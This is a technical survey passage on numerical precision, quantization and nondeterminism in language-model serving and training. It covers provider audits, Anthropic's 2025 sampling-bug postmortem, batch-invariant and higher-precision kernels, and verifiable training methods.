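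Some APIs return the log probabilities of tokens as well as text. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, shows how to identify a number format from 20 of these values. Software computes them by subtracting the same constant from every logit. The auditor looks for a constant that can be added back to all 20 values to give numbers that a given format can represent. For example, adding 20.40 to −0.65, −1.15 and −2.40 gives 19.75, 19.25 and 18.00, which are all multiples of 0.125, the BF16 spacing in that range. Three values could fit by chance, but 20 are unlikely to. Using this method, the team found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used FP32 logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16. The weights may be in a different format from the logits, since many quantized models keep the last layer in higher precision.

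### Provider checks in 2025 and 2026

*DiFR* includes a check of five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. The researchers asked each for greedy answers to 2,000 prompts, then ran the answers through their own BF16 copy of the model. For every token, they recorded how far the copy's logit for the provider's token fell below its highest logit. The score was zero if both chose the same token, and 0.20 if, for example, the copy gave its own top token 14.30 and the provider's token 14.10. They averaged the scores over about 500,000 tokens per provider and compared the averages with those of local copies that used FP8 weights, an FP8 key-value cache or 4-bit weights.

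Groq's score lay between those of the BF16 copy and the copy with an FP8 cache, which fits the near-BF16 setup it advertised. SiliconFlow advertised FP8 and scored close to the FP8 copy. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older version of Llama's chat template (the fixed text that a server wraps around a user's message), with an older system prompt. The researchers think this accounts for much of the difference, but did not measure how much. They give no explanation for Hyperbolic's score.

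A server with the right template and number format can still look quantized to an auditor who sees only its score. In a separate experiment, *DiFR* compared two software libraries running Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in BF16 on the same type of GPU. Measured against a vLLM reference, the unquantized Hugging Face copy had an average score of 0.06, higher than vLLM copies with an FP8 cache (0.02) or 4-bit weights (0.05). Two 8-billion-parameter models without experts showed no such gap between the libraries, so the amount of harmless variation has to be measured for each model.

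Audit results also go out of date. Groq's Llama 3.1 8B endpoint failed in summer 2024 but looked close to BF16 in November 2025, while DeepInfra's passed in 2024 and diverged in 2025. Some of these changes may be due to differences in the audits' prompts and tests, but a provider can change its template or software at any time.

Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Token Arena*, propose continuous measurement instead. Their first release covers 78 endpoints from 33 providers. It scores each endpoint's fidelity on 1,024 fixed prompts:

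fidelity = 100 × (1 − divergence / Z)

The divergence measures how much the endpoint's token probabilities differ from a reference's, and Z is a scaling constant. The most detailed results are for 19 endpoints that serve gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

| Provider's label | Endpoints | Mean fidelity | MATH-500, compared with reference | AIME 2025, compared with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
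| BF16 | 13 | 99.7 | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |
| FP8, "Turbo" or "Fast" | 6 | 92.1 | −5.5 points | −9.0 points |

A simple knowledge test showed no gap between the two groups, so a provider that tests only general knowledge could miss the loss in mathematics. The 9-point loss on AIME amounts to fewer than three problems, but it is an average over six endpoints. The spread between individual endpoints is less certain because the paper's introduction gives the largest AIME gap as 12.5 points, while the detailed results range from 41.5% to 51.0%, a gap of 9.5 points.

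*Token Arena* presents this as a way to detect undisclosed quantization. However, the six low-fidelity endpoints already had labels that set them apart, so the result shows that the score separates known groups. "Turbo" and "Fast" services may also differ from standard ones in ways other than number format. In addition, the reference is a third-party endpoint run by Cerebras rather than a copy the researchers controlled, and any fault in it would lower the fidelity scores of providers that serve the model correctly.

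### Kimi's vendor tests

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, tests other companies' versions of its own models. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* concentrates on tool calls, in which a model asks outside software to do something, such as run a search. The test compares how often a vendor's model calls a tool on the same prompts as Moonshot's own service. EvalScope, a testing library that includes the benchmark, describes the measure as an F1 score:

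similarity = 2 × prompts on which both call a tool / (vendor's calls + official calls)

If the official service calls a tool on 1,274 prompts, a vendor on 1,300, and both on 1,100 of the same prompts, the similarity is 85%. According to *DiFR*, some vendors scored only 61 to 72% in an early round. These scores partly reflect chance, because the test samples tokens at random. In the round of November 15, 2025, Moonshot's own two endpoints made 1,274 and 1,398 tool calls.

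Another measure is the share of tool calls whose arguments follow the required format. Some results from the same round follow.

| Service | Tool calls | Calls in the required format |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% |
| DeepInfra, Fireworks, Infinigence and NovitaAI | 1,257 to 1,453 | 100% |
| SiliconFlow | 1,305 | 99.77% |
| Chutes | 1,271 | 96.70% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 76.00% |
| SGLang | 1,269 | 73.13% |
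| Volcengine | 1,330 | 72.86% |

vLLM and SGLang are open-source serving programs rather than companies, so a vendor that installed either one without changes might have had similar problems. Moonshot's table does not list number formats, so it can't separate rounding from other causes. But rounding changes a few near-ties, and it would be a surprising reason for a quarter of all calls to break the format when several vendors made no such errors. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* treats the gap as a debugging problem in how the program ran the model.

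Moonshot replaced this test with a broader one when it released Kimi K2.6 in 2026. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes how the company investigated reports of odd benchmark scores and traced a significant portion of them to wrong decoding settings. In response, Moonshot made its own API enforce a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode. (Top-p sampling considers only the most probable tokens, up to a set total probability.) On another benchmark, Moonshot still found widespread differences between its own service and others.

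The new test therefore first checks that a vendor's API applies the right settings, then measures the model. Three of the five benchmarks cover reading text in images, understanding pictures and calling tools. The other two are a long coding task and AIME 2025, which Moonshot chose because long answers reveal cache bugs and quantization damage that short ones don't. The full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Checking the settings first rules out one common software error before anyone blames the arithmetic, but a low AIME score could still come from either a bug or a coarse number format.

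### Published files that do not work

People who run a model on their own computer can choose the file, but someone else has usually quantized it. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested how many such files work at all. The sample was all 305 files in 15 model lines of the official Ollama library that were at most 8 GB, followed instructions and could write code. Patodiya first tested each file on 15 easy Python problems. If a file solved two or fewer but a more precise version of the same model did well, Patodiya then tested the file on all 164 problems of HumanEval+, a larger benchmark.

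Seven of the 305 files, or 2.3% (interval 1.1 to 4.7%), were non-functional, which Patodiya defines as solving under 10% of the larger problem set. Six of them solved no problems, and the seventh solved six. Four were versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, two of Llama 3.2 1B and one of Phi-3.5-mini. All seven were among the 48 files that used nominal 2- or 3-bit formats for models of at most 4 billion parameters, so 14.6% of that group was non-functional.

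The failures are easy to miss without checking the output, because the files load normally and generate text at normal speed. When asked for a one-line function, one file produced an introduction, the function's name and a description, but no code to perform the task.

To find the cause, Patodiya downloaded the original weights of five of the seven models and quantized them again without calibration. The stored weights were all identical to those in the Ollama files. Ollama had therefore converted the models correctly, but quantization without calibration doesn't work for them. In an earlier version of the study, Patodiya had blamed defective conversion, based on a comparison of the Ollama files with calibrated files from another publisher.

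Calibration here means using an importance matrix, which records the typical size of the activations on sample text and gives more weight to rounding errors where activations are large. In three of the four failing formats, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B solved none of the 164 problems without this matrix and between 76 and 113 with it, using the same source weights and the same formats for each part of the model. In the fourth, no calibrated version solved more than 30. Ollama's 4-bit file solved 132. The smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B passed the first test under the same recipe without calibration, so nobody could have predicted the failures from the recipe or the number of bits alone.

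Other files did badly for reasons unrelated to precision. Two files of a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, from a publisher on Hugging Face, had no chat template, so the software used a generic one. They solved 16 and 18 of the 164 problems. With the correct template, they solved 98 and 101. Twelve files of a smaller DeepSeek model scored poorly in every format, including unquantized FP16. They lacked a setting that controls how the software splits text into tokens, but 14 other files without that setting worked, so Patodiya did not determine the cause.

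Two of the seven failures also remain unexplained, because Patodiya did not rebuild the Llama files. The count covers only Python programming, and Kadadekar's tests of AWQ and GPTQ copies showed that a quantized model can write good code while refusing fewer harmful requests. Ollama's pages stated neither the quantization recipe nor whether anyone had tested a file. The five files that Patodiya rebuilt were still available, unchanged, in October 2026.

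### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of a live service. In August and early September 2025, users complained that the company's Claude models had become worse. Anthropic found three separate faults and stated that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

Anthropic's Jason Clinton had already answered similar complaints in April 2024, explaining that identical servers all load the same unchanging model file and run the same software (Willison, 2024, *15th April 2024*). An unchanged file rules out a change in the weights, but not a fault in the software around them. By 2025 Anthropic was serving Claude on three types of chip (NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium), and each needed its own optimizations.

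Two of the faults had nothing to do with number formats, as far as Anthropic's account shows:

- **Routing.** From August 5, the system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour of August 31, after a routine change in how the system spread its load. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a much worse experience than others.
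- **Corrupted output.** On August 25, engineers deployed a wrong configuration to TPU servers. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters. They reversed the change on September 2.

The third fault began with a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. Claude computes the probability of each possible next token, discards the least likely ones by top-p sampling, and draws from the rest. On TPUs the model is split across dozens of chips, so the software has to sort probabilities stored on different chips.

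1. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU software occasionally discarded the most probable token when the temperature was zero, the setting at which the model should always choose that token. Engineers added a workaround.
2. They later traced the error to mixed precision. The model computed probabilities in BF16, but the TPU's vector processor works in FP32, and by default Google's XLA compiler may convert some operations to FP32 for speed. Different steps therefore compared the same probabilities at different precision.
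3. On August 26, 2025, they deployed new sampling code that fixed the mismatch, and removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary.
4. The workaround had also been hiding a fault in the compiler. This affected "approximate top-k", a fast method of finding the most probable tokens. The method may make mistakes among very unlikely tokens, which hardly matters, but the compiled version sometimes returned completely wrong results.

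Suppose token A has a probability of 0.4012 and token B has 0.4008. A step that works in FP32 ranks A first, but BF16 numbers of this size are about 0.002 apart, so a step that works in BF16 rounds both to 0.4004 and may choose B. When parts of the software disagreed like this about which token was first, the most probable token could disappear from the list.

Rounding thus caused the December 2024 error, and the compiler fault caused the bad answers of August 2025. *DiFR* mixes up two of the faults when it attributes the Thai and Chinese characters to the loss of the most likely tokens.

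The compiler fault was hard to find because it appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. It also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic notes that the code gave correct results on a CPU. The company confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, although it could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4. It removed the new code from all three, switched to an exact method of finding the top tokens, and moved more operations to FP32, which slightly reduced efficiency.

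Before releasing a change to all users, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, checks some answers by hand, and tests the change on a small group. These steps did not reveal the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a wrong token in the middle of an answer may not change the final score. The evaluations were also noisy, and each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations where users had seen problems.

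Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations and a plan to run quality tests continuously on its production systems. That would narrow the gap between the setup it tests and the one users get, at least for quality. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who criticized an apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code individually. A test that compared the fast top-k method with an exact one on many batch sizes might have caught the compiler fault, which a broad benchmark of finished answers missed.

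A later episode shows how little users can tell about the cause of a problem from its symptoms. In spring 2026, customers again complained for about a month, this time about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to the software engineering blog post *Anthropic's April 23 Postmortem* (ice-ice-bear, 2026), the company traced the problem to three changes to the product, not to the systems that run the model. One line added to the system prompt had lowered an evaluation score by 3%.

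### Refusals on live services

None of these audits or incident reports measures the effect on safety or gives a refusal rate. The software released with *Token Arena* includes a test for differences in refusals, but its published analyses cover accuracy, fidelity, price and energy. Anthropic reports that its safety evaluations did not reveal the decline in quality, but does not say whether Claude refused more or fewer harmful requests during those weeks. The audits and reports show that models with the same name and weights behave differently on different services, but they seldom identify the cause.

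An auditor could measure refusals directly by sending harmful prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of prompts needed is roughly

n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall in the refusal rate from 90% to 85% takes about 680 prompts, with one answer from each service to each prompt. That is far more than the 20 to 25 prompts per task in the 2024 audit, but it would still cost little. The auditor would first have to give the trusted copy the provider's chat template, system prompt and decoding settings. Otherwise, a difference in any of these could lower the refusal rate, and changing the number format would not fix it.

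## Experiments that remove the numerical differences, and what they cost

Engineers can also force two setups to do exactly the same arithmetic. If a difference in behaviour then disappears, the arithmetic caused it. Kadadekar used this method to attribute 22 changed safety labels to batching, because none of them changed under batch-invariant kernels.

This kind of experiment can also show which operation causes the differences. In *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026), a BF16 language model run twice in the same process gave matching results at only 30% of positions. PyTorch's deterministic mode did not help. Switching off NVIDIA's cuDNN attention kernel made the results match at every position without slowing the model.

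### One prompt, 80 answers

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The first 102 tokens were identical in every answer. Then 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When Thinking Machines repeated the test with batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

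Three operations in a language model add up many numbers for each token, and each needed a new kernel. One of them, normalization, rescales a token's activations using the sum of their squares. A standard kernel splits this sum across cores when the batch is too small to keep every core busy. The batch-invariant kernel always computes a token's whole sum on one core.

For matrix multiplication, the team used the same tile size and matrix instruction for every batch size, and never split a sum between cores. The resulting kernel is about 20% slower than NVIDIA's cuBLAS library and loses a lot of speed in very small batches.

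Attention is harder because its sums run over all the earlier tokens, and a server may process those tokens in pieces. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, and 80 of a text's 128 tokens are already in the key-value cache. If the kernel handles cached and new tokens separately, it needs three blocks for the first 80 and two for the other 48. A server that processes all 128 at once needs four blocks, so it adds the numbers in a different order. To avoid this, the team's software writes the new tokens into the cache before computing attention, which keeps the block boundaries in the same places.

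Attention over a long text must also split its sums across cores, or a single request would take too long. In standard kernels, the number of parts depends on how busy the chip is. Thinking Machines fixed the size of each part instead. With parts of 256 tokens, a text of 1,000 tokens is always split into three parts of 256 and one of 232, whatever else is in the batch.

Generating 1,000 short answers with an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds with standard kernels and 42 seconds, or 62% longer, with the faster of two batch-invariant versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the serving program SGLang adopted these kernels. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the slowdown in SGLang was about 34%.

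### Fixing the choice of kernel

The slowdown can be much larger on servers that split a model over several GPUs. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM on four H100s. These modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings, depending on the program, model and workload. Some of the largest slowdowns occurred on overloaded servers whose queues kept growing.

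The deterministic modes are slow because they use one conservative kernel for each operation. Xin and colleagues point out that many fast kernels are batch-invariant once their settings are fixed. The batch affects the result only because the server uses it to choose a kernel and its settings. Their system, Detent, analyses the code that makes this choice, finds the few values through which the batch can affect it, and holds them constant. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it had to fix only six. With Detent, the server took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as with standard settings.

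The team also gave a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load, to measure how much load alone changes its answers. With standard settings, the text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, while accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. With Detent, the text was identical on every problem at the two higher loads. The text could differ at the lowest load, where Detent chose different fixed values to suit the traffic.

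Retuning Detent for new traffic therefore creates a new numerical setup, so the operator should repeat any safety test that depends on individual answers. Keeping the old values avoids this, but values tuned for one kind of traffic made another kind up to 4.17 times slower.

Detent can't make every number format batch-invariant. If a server converts activations to FP8 with one step size for the whole batch, requests still affect each other, as texts did in the INT8 classifiers that Kasa and colleagues tested. To prevent this, the server needs a separate step size for each token or a fixed one. Image generators have had less attention than language models, and *Reproducible by Seed?* reports no known equivalent fix that anyone has evaluated for them.

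### Reinforcement learning with matching arithmetic

With batch-invariant kernels, the generator and the trainer in reinforcement learning can compute identical probabilities. Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems in three ways. When the probabilities differed and nothing corrected for the difference, the reward collapsed at around step 318. Training went smoothly when the probabilities matched bit for bit. It also went smoothly with importance weighting, a much simpler correction, though the probabilities still differed.

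Xin and colleagues repeated the BF16 training recipe that had collapsed for Qi and colleagues. With standard software, the reward fell from 0.73 at step 299 to 0.44 at step 500, and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 29.2% to 8.5%. With matching arithmetic, the reward reached 0.84 in a 600-step run, but each token took 18% more time.

Both runs used BF16, so this experiment removed the mismatch but kept the coarse rounding. The mismatch is therefore the more likely cause of the collapse. One pair of runs is weak evidence because training runs vary for many reasons, but Zhong and colleagues also found that a matching generator kept training stable.

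### Higher precision instead of a fixed order

Yuan and colleagues proposed LayerCast in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. It makes rounding errors so small that they rarely change a token, even though the reduction order can still vary. It stores the weights in BF16, converts each layer's weights to FP32 just before using them, and does all the arithmetic in FP32. This takes 34% less memory than storing everything in FP32. Across different batch sizes and GPU configurations, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

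LayerCast saves memory but not time, because FP32 arithmetic can't use the 16-bit matrix units that give GPUs most of their speed. In *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026) found that each token took 4.2 to 13.1 times as long as in BF16, depending on the model and chip.

They propose HEAL, a method with less overhead. They found that most kernels already compute in FP32 internally and lose precision mainly when they round a result to 16 bits for the next kernel. HEAL keeps more digits at these points. For example, it splits an activation into a main part and a small remainder, stores both in FP16, and multiplies each on the fast matrix units. A lighter version leaves out the remainder and uses FP32 for only some of the values passed between layers.

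The table shows results for Qwen3-14B on medical, legal and financial questions. An answer counts as flipped if it differs from the answer given by an FP32 run on an H100. The flip rates are averages over NVIDIA's A100 and H100 and AMD's MI300X.

| Method | Answers that flip | Time per token on an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8.03% | 41.7 ms |
| HEAL, light version | 1.36% | 47.5 ms |
| HEAL, full version | 0.07% | 91.7 ms |
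| FP32 with LayerCast | 0.01% | 546.5 ms |

The light version removes five sixths of the flips and takes 14% longer. Zhu and colleagues also argue that flips are rare once the error is below a certain threshold, but other measurements suggest that they decline steadily as the error shrinks. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* examined 2.6 million tokens from three models. The two highest logits were within 0.1 of each other at about 1% of positions, and within 0.001 at about 0.01%. Making the error ten times smaller therefore makes flips about ten times rarer but never removes them entirely.

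### Agreement across GPU generations

Batch-invariant kernels don't make different types of chip produce the same results, because the chips' libraries and matrix units still differ. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, from September 2026, compared greedy answers on an A100, an L40S and an H100. With ordinary BF16 arithmetic, the text differed between at least two of the three GPUs on 31 to 100% of problems, depending on the model and benchmark.

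The team's method, ReproFuse, also stores weights in 16 bits and computes in FP32, but in the linear layers, which do most of the multiplication, it fixes everything that could vary between chips. It uses the ordinary FP32 units, whose rounding follows the IEEE 754 standard on every chip, instead of the matrix units. It splits long sums at points that depend only on their length and adds the parts in a fixed order.

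ReproFuse also chooses each kernel from matrix shape alone. When the team instead chose the fastest kernel on each GPU, the choice was the same across all three GPUs for only 3 of 9 shapes. Repeating the search on a single GPU changed the choice for one shape.

With ReproFuse, the linear layers gave bit-for-bit identical results on the three GPUs in all seven test cases. LayerCast did not achieve this in any of them. ReproFuse also produced identical whole answers on all three GPUs in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In the twelfth, the text differed on one mathematics problem because of an attention kernel on the H100 that ReproFuse does not replace. LayerCast left differences in five combinations, affecting up to 0.51% of problems.

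ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, largely because it reads 16-bit weights from memory where LayerCast reads 32-bit copies. Avoiding the matrix units still makes it much slower than using TF32, a reduced-precision format that those units support. A typical matrix multiplication took 2.4 times as long during generation and 5.6 times as long when reading a prompt. The answers came from models of at most 8 billion parameters, each on a single NVIDIA GPU, so these experiments don't show whether answers would match on other vendors' chips or across several GPUs.

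The team also found that some apparent GPU differences came from the prompt. Llama 3.2's chat template inserts the current date, so tests that ran past midnight used different prompts. As a result, up to 37.6% of answers appeared to depend on the GPU in runs that would otherwise have agreed completely.

*Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* describes RepDL, a system that makes training and inference bitwise identical across machines by combining a fixed order of operations with correct rounding. Correct rounding means returning the representable number nearest to the exact result, so only one answer is permitted. This matters for functions such as exponentials. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) explains that the standard doesn't require correct rounding for them and that libraries on different platforms return different results.

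RepDL's rules presumably also exclude matrix units that cut off low bits, so ReproFuse's slowdown may roughly indicate how much RepDL slows computation. Even if two machines running RepDL agree exactly, their answers can differ from those of an ordinary server with the same weights.

Exact arithmetic removes the need for a fixed order of addition, because without rounding the sum is the same in any order. Computing sums of 64-bit numbers exactly, whatever their values, takes several times the work, but exact sums are easier in low-precision formats. The product of two 4-bit floating-point numbers is always a multiple of 0.25 and at most 36, so an FP32 total can add more than 100,000 such products without rounding, before scaling factors are applied.

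*CertiSum* (2026) presents a 4-bit training method that gives bitwise identical results across platforms and different ways of dividing the work between chips. Scaling factors can make sums inexact, so the method checks the actual numbers during the run to confirm that the sums are exact. The paper also notes that earlier systems with a fixed order of operations give different results when the division of work between chips changes.

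### Deterministic training at DeepSeek

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its large language model, describes using deterministic, batch-invariant kernels in pretraining, post-training and inference. DeepSeek aimed to make training runs reproducible and to have all three stages compute the same values bit for bit. The larger version of the model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, and was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, according to a summary page titled *DeepSeek-V4 Technical Report*.

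DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS with its own library and stopped splitting sums in most matrix multiplications. For attention, it wrote two kernels that add numbers in the same order. One processes each text on a single core, which is efficient while all the cores are busy. The other spreads each text over several cores, and the server uses it for the last few texts, when the first kernel would leave many cores idle.

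DeepSeek replaced atomic additions in the backward pass by giving each core its own place to store partial gradients and then adding these in a fixed order. In the expert layers, a token's position in a shared buffer used to depend on which chip wrote first, so the software now calculates each position in advance.

DeepSeek describes the total overhead as minimal and the overhead of batch-invariant attention as negligible, but gives no percentage for the total. It reports that its matrix multiplication matches or beats the standard method in most major cases. The company mainly wanted to find bugs and explain sudden jumps in the training loss, which is easier when engineers can exactly replay the steps before a jump.

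### Training that an auditor can repeat

A customer who pays another company to train a model can't easily check that the company used the agreed data and did not add a backdoor. In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues proposed that an auditor repeat the run and compare the weights. This fails if the auditor's GPU rounds differently from the company's, because the weights would then differ even if the company had been honest.

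In their method, the trainer and the auditor both compute each operation in FP64 and round the result to FP32. This removes most differences between GPUs, but the rounded values can still differ when the two FP64 results lie on opposite sides of the midpoint between adjacent FP32 values. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded in such cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

For example, if both sides round to whole numbers and the trainer computes 2.4999 while the auditor computes 2.5001, the trainer rounds to 2 and records "down", and the auditor follows the record and also rounds down to 2. But if the trainer computes 3.0001 and the auditor 2.9999, the auditor would get 2 instead of 3 by following a record of "down". So the trainer records nothing when its result is close to a representable number, and both sides round normally.

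Each side also stores short fingerprints of the weights at regular intervals. If the final fingerprints differ, a binary search finds the first interval where the two runs diverge, and a judge needs to recompute only that interval.

The method gave identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU for ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and GPT-2, with 117 million. An earlier approach that compared weights at every step would need more than 140 times as much storage and could still make mistakes. Even with the rounding records, the auditor must repeat the whole training run, and FP64 arithmetic is slow on most chips. This may be acceptable for a small model but would be very expensive for a frontier one. Cryptographic proofs avoid repeating the run, but one system took 22 minutes to prove a single training step on 16 images.

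Later projects have tried to make audits easier. *OPEN-1B* (2026) provides software that can check any single pretraining step of its model on NVIDIA GPUs, ordinary processors or Apple chips, so an auditor can sample steps without repeating the full run. Verde (2025) keeps the order of addition the same on different hardware. According to *CertiSum*, Verde relies on all chips rounding in the same way, which they don't do in low-precision formats, and it doesn't cover sums across several GPUs.

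These audits check how the weights were produced and don't test the model's behavior. A company can follow an agreed training recipe exactly and still produce a model that answers harmful requests.

### Repeatable results and representative ones

Determinism makes a result repeatable, meaning that the same setup gives it every time, but the result may still not be representative of what other prompts, random draws or training runs would give.

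Suppose 1,000 harmful prompts each have a 0.8% chance of getting a compliant answer, depending on the server's load. Each time all 1,000 are sent to an ordinary server, about eight get compliant answers, but which ones do varies. Batch-invariant kernels fix the outcome for each prompt. If each prompt still has a 0.8% chance of being fixed as compliant, about eight prompts get compliant answers every time and the rest never do. The average compliance rate is the same, but a developer can find and study those eight failures more easily, and an attacker who finds one can use it reliably.

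Most services also sample tokens at random. Batch-invariant kernels make the probabilities reproducible, but a different random draw can still turn a refusal into compliance. A safety test with one seed covers only one of the answers customers might receive, so developers need to sample several answers to each prompt.

Deterministic training also can't show how far a single model is from the average for its training recipe. Chang and colleagues estimated that a single model's average non-refusal rate typically lies 3.44 percentage points from the recipe's long-run average. Repeating a fully deterministic run ten times would produce the same model each time, with the same error. Averaging four runs with different seeds would halve the error to about 1.7 points. This error matters a great deal to a developer who wants to claim that a new data filter makes models safer, but little to one who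 tests the exact weights it will release.

Even with deterministic training, one run per recipe isn't enough for such a comparison to be reliable. Training amplifies tiny changes, so adding the filter would produce a different model even if the filter had no real effect on safety. The developer still needs several runs with the filter and several without it.

A second pretraining run roughly doubles the cost of pretraining, whereas DeepSeek describes the overhead of determinism as minimal. Deterministic training is therefore affordable for a large model even when repeating the pretraining is not, but it can't provide the same information.

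For a finished model, the comparison is closer. At full load, Detent handled about 6% fewer requests than the standard server, so a service that answers a million requests a day would need enough extra computing power for about 60,000 to 70,000 more. The large paired test described earlier, with 24,500 prompts on each of two setups, needs 49,000 answers, and the developer has to repeat it only when the setup changes. Repeated testing therefore usually takes less computing power, although people also have to check the changed labels. Unlike those tests, batch invariance ensures that each prompt's result holds at every level of load, as long as the rest of the setup stays the same.

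Some systems make only selected requests deterministic. *LLM-42* generates text with fast kernels, checks it against a fixed calculation, and goes back if a token differs. Xin and colleagues compared it with their own system, Detent. In their tests, LLM-42's median response time was 15 to 20% longer than Detent's when 2% of requests were deterministic, and four to five times as long when all of them were. An operator could save money by using deterministic mode only for safety tests, but the tests would then run on a different numerical setup from the one customers use.
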